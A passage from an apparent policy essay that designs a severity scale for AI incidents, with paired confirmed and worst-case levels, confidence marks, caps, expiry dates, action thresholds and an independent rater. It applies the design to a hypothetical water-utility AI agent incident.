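If both levels were published, journalists would probably quote the higher one and the company's press office the lower one. A single number can also mislead, because readers may take a 2 to mean that there is no danger, or a 5 to mean that a disaster has happened. A fixed wording, such as "Level 2 so far, Level 4 possible, next rating due by Monday", would make selective quotation harder, though some newspapers would shorten it anyway. An experiment like LeClerc and Joslyn's, in which volunteers made better decisions when they also saw the odds, could test whether readers understand a pair of levels.

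Each level also needs a confidence mark. Under the framework's first criterion, confidence is high when the cause is known or observed, medium when it is likely and low when it is unclear or disputed. The same marks would work for the extent of the harm.

Managers may treat "low confidence" as permission to wait, and cautious raters may attach it to every rating. Gomez and colleagues address the first problem by keeping a doubtful incident in the process while someone gathers more evidence. A rater who marks a level as low confidence should also have to name the missing evidence and the person responsible for finding it. Gomez and colleagues accept that a low-confidence escalation can cause unnecessary alarm and weaken trust in the system. Marking the level as low confidence doesn't remove that risk, but it makes a later correction easier to explain.

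### A cap and an expiry date

INES uses one number for actual and potential harm and caps near misses at Level 3. An AI scale with separate numbers for confirmed harm and the worst case could set a higher cap. For example, it could allow a worst-case level of up to 4 based on potential alone, and 5 only once serious harm of that kind has begun, so that a published 5 would always mean a disaster was under way.

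The cap would give the possible poisoning of one town the same level as the possible poisoning of a hundred. The rater should therefore publish a short description of the scenario and its estimated odds alongside the level. The cap also wouldn't prevent the crowding at the top of the scale that security teams face with software flaws, because incidents would cluster at level 4. To rank incidents within a level, people would still need the odds or a measure of how many safeguards remained, like the number in the aviation scheme. The main benefit is that false alarms would no longer be rated at the top level. The cap wouldn't hinder emergency action if that action depended on listed triggers and on separate thresholds for each step.

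Every provisional level should also have an expiry date, as American terrorism alerts have had since 2011, so that it doesn't stay in force by default.

A company might then read its logs slowly and hope that the level lapses. Expiry should therefore require a new rating and never lower the level automatically. If evidence is still missing, the rater can renew the worst case but has to explain publicly why the evidence is missing. Frequent renewals might look indecisive, which is a concern the IAEA has about changing ratings. Announcing the dates in advance should reduce that impression, because people expect a scheduled update.

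### Separate thresholds and an independent rater

Each action that depends on a level needs its own threshold. Steps that take few resources and can be reversed could start at a worst-case level of 3. Steps that take many resources or are permanent could require a high confirmed level, or a probability above the figure the cost-loss rule gives. Legal reporting would follow the categories in the law. The nuclear classes already work in a similar way, since each one triggers different actions.

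A table of thresholds is one more thing to consult during an emergency, but plant staff can classify an emergency in 15 minutes because others wrote the conditions beforehand. Anyone who dislikes an action also has a reason to argue for a level just below its threshold, though the temptation is weaker when the level triggers only minor steps. The number of alerts may be a bigger problem. Sidhu and colleagues note that operators already have to sort many automated alerts from AI systems, and that the burden may grow as the systems become more complex. If a worst case of 3 comes up every day, the people who receive the alerts will need to raise the threshold.

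The developer should not have the final say on the level. Gomez and colleagues find that developers usually see a danger first and have the least incentive to report it. In the UK, only law enforcement and the NCSC, the government's cyber security authority, can assign a cyber incident its category. IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025) reports that a separate expert body, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, rates realised losses from 1 to 5, based on how many organisations lost at least £1,000 and how much they lost in total. In the US, the affected agency decides whether to declare a "major incident", which it must report to Congress within seven days. If US-CERT rates the incident Level 3 or higher, it will suggest that the agency declare one.

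An outside rater is slower and has less information than the organization where the incident happened. American nuclear plants classify their own emergencies because nobody outside could do it in 15 minutes. An AI developer could likewise assign the first severity level within hours, using a published list of conditions, and an independent rater could then confirm or replace it.

An independent rater also needs access to the evidence. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of one of OpenAI's 2026 incidents worked on the company's premises. OpenAI influenced the emphasis of their report and could remove non-public information from it, and most of the underlying data remain sealed. The paper calls for a standard on what evidence organisations must preserve and who may examine it. Without that access, an independent rater might only be endorsing the company's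 account. A regulator may also rate too high to avoid blame, so someone should compare its past ratings with what happened, as the Australian forecasters did.

### The water incident under the whole design

On Wednesday evening, the third day, the company that sold the water agent proposes Level 2 for both the confirmed level and the worst case, arguing that an intruder probably made the logins and has lost interest. The independent rater has read the same 20 sets of logs, accepts the confirmed 2 and sets the worst case at 4. Piet's scenario would be a 5, but nobody has found anyone poisoned, so the cap limits the worst case to 4. The quantile rule also gives 4 if understating severity is five times as bad as overstating it. The rater reports high confidence in the confirmed level but low confidence in the worst case, because 120 sets of logs are unread. The rater marks the cause as unclear,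 which keeps the incident on the AI scale for now. Both levels expire on Monday, when engineers expect to have finished reading the logs.

A worst case of 4 is enough to start the less disruptive steps. The company suspends the agent's account, the 140 utilities check their chlorine dosing by hand, and health officials ask hospitals to report chemical burns to the throat. Cutting off the water requires either a confirmed 4 or a probability of a 4 above the cost-loss threshold. Neither condition is met, so the water stays on.

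| Day | If a utility sent out over-chlorinated water | If the remaining logs are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, day 3 | Confirmed 2, worst case 4 | Confirmed 2, worst case 4 |
| Thursday, day 4 | A hospital reports burns, and tests confirm dozens of cases: confirmed 4, worst case 5 | No change |
| Monday, day 8 | Confirmed 4, with the worst case depending on the remaining logs | Confirmed 2, worst case 2 |

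In the original version of the poisoning, the lag was eight days. Here the worst-case level gives the doctors a reason to report the burns, which could cut the lag to two days. The hospitals might still miss the connection, for example if the patients had mild symptoms and went to several clinics. The confirmed level would then stay at 2 until someone read the right log.

If the logs are clean, the worst-case rating was two levels too high for five days, and the overtime for scheduling repairs by hand cost at most $100,000. On Monday the rater publishes the final rating of Level 2 and the number of logs examined. The rater also tells newspapers that reported a possible Level 4 why the worst case has fallen.
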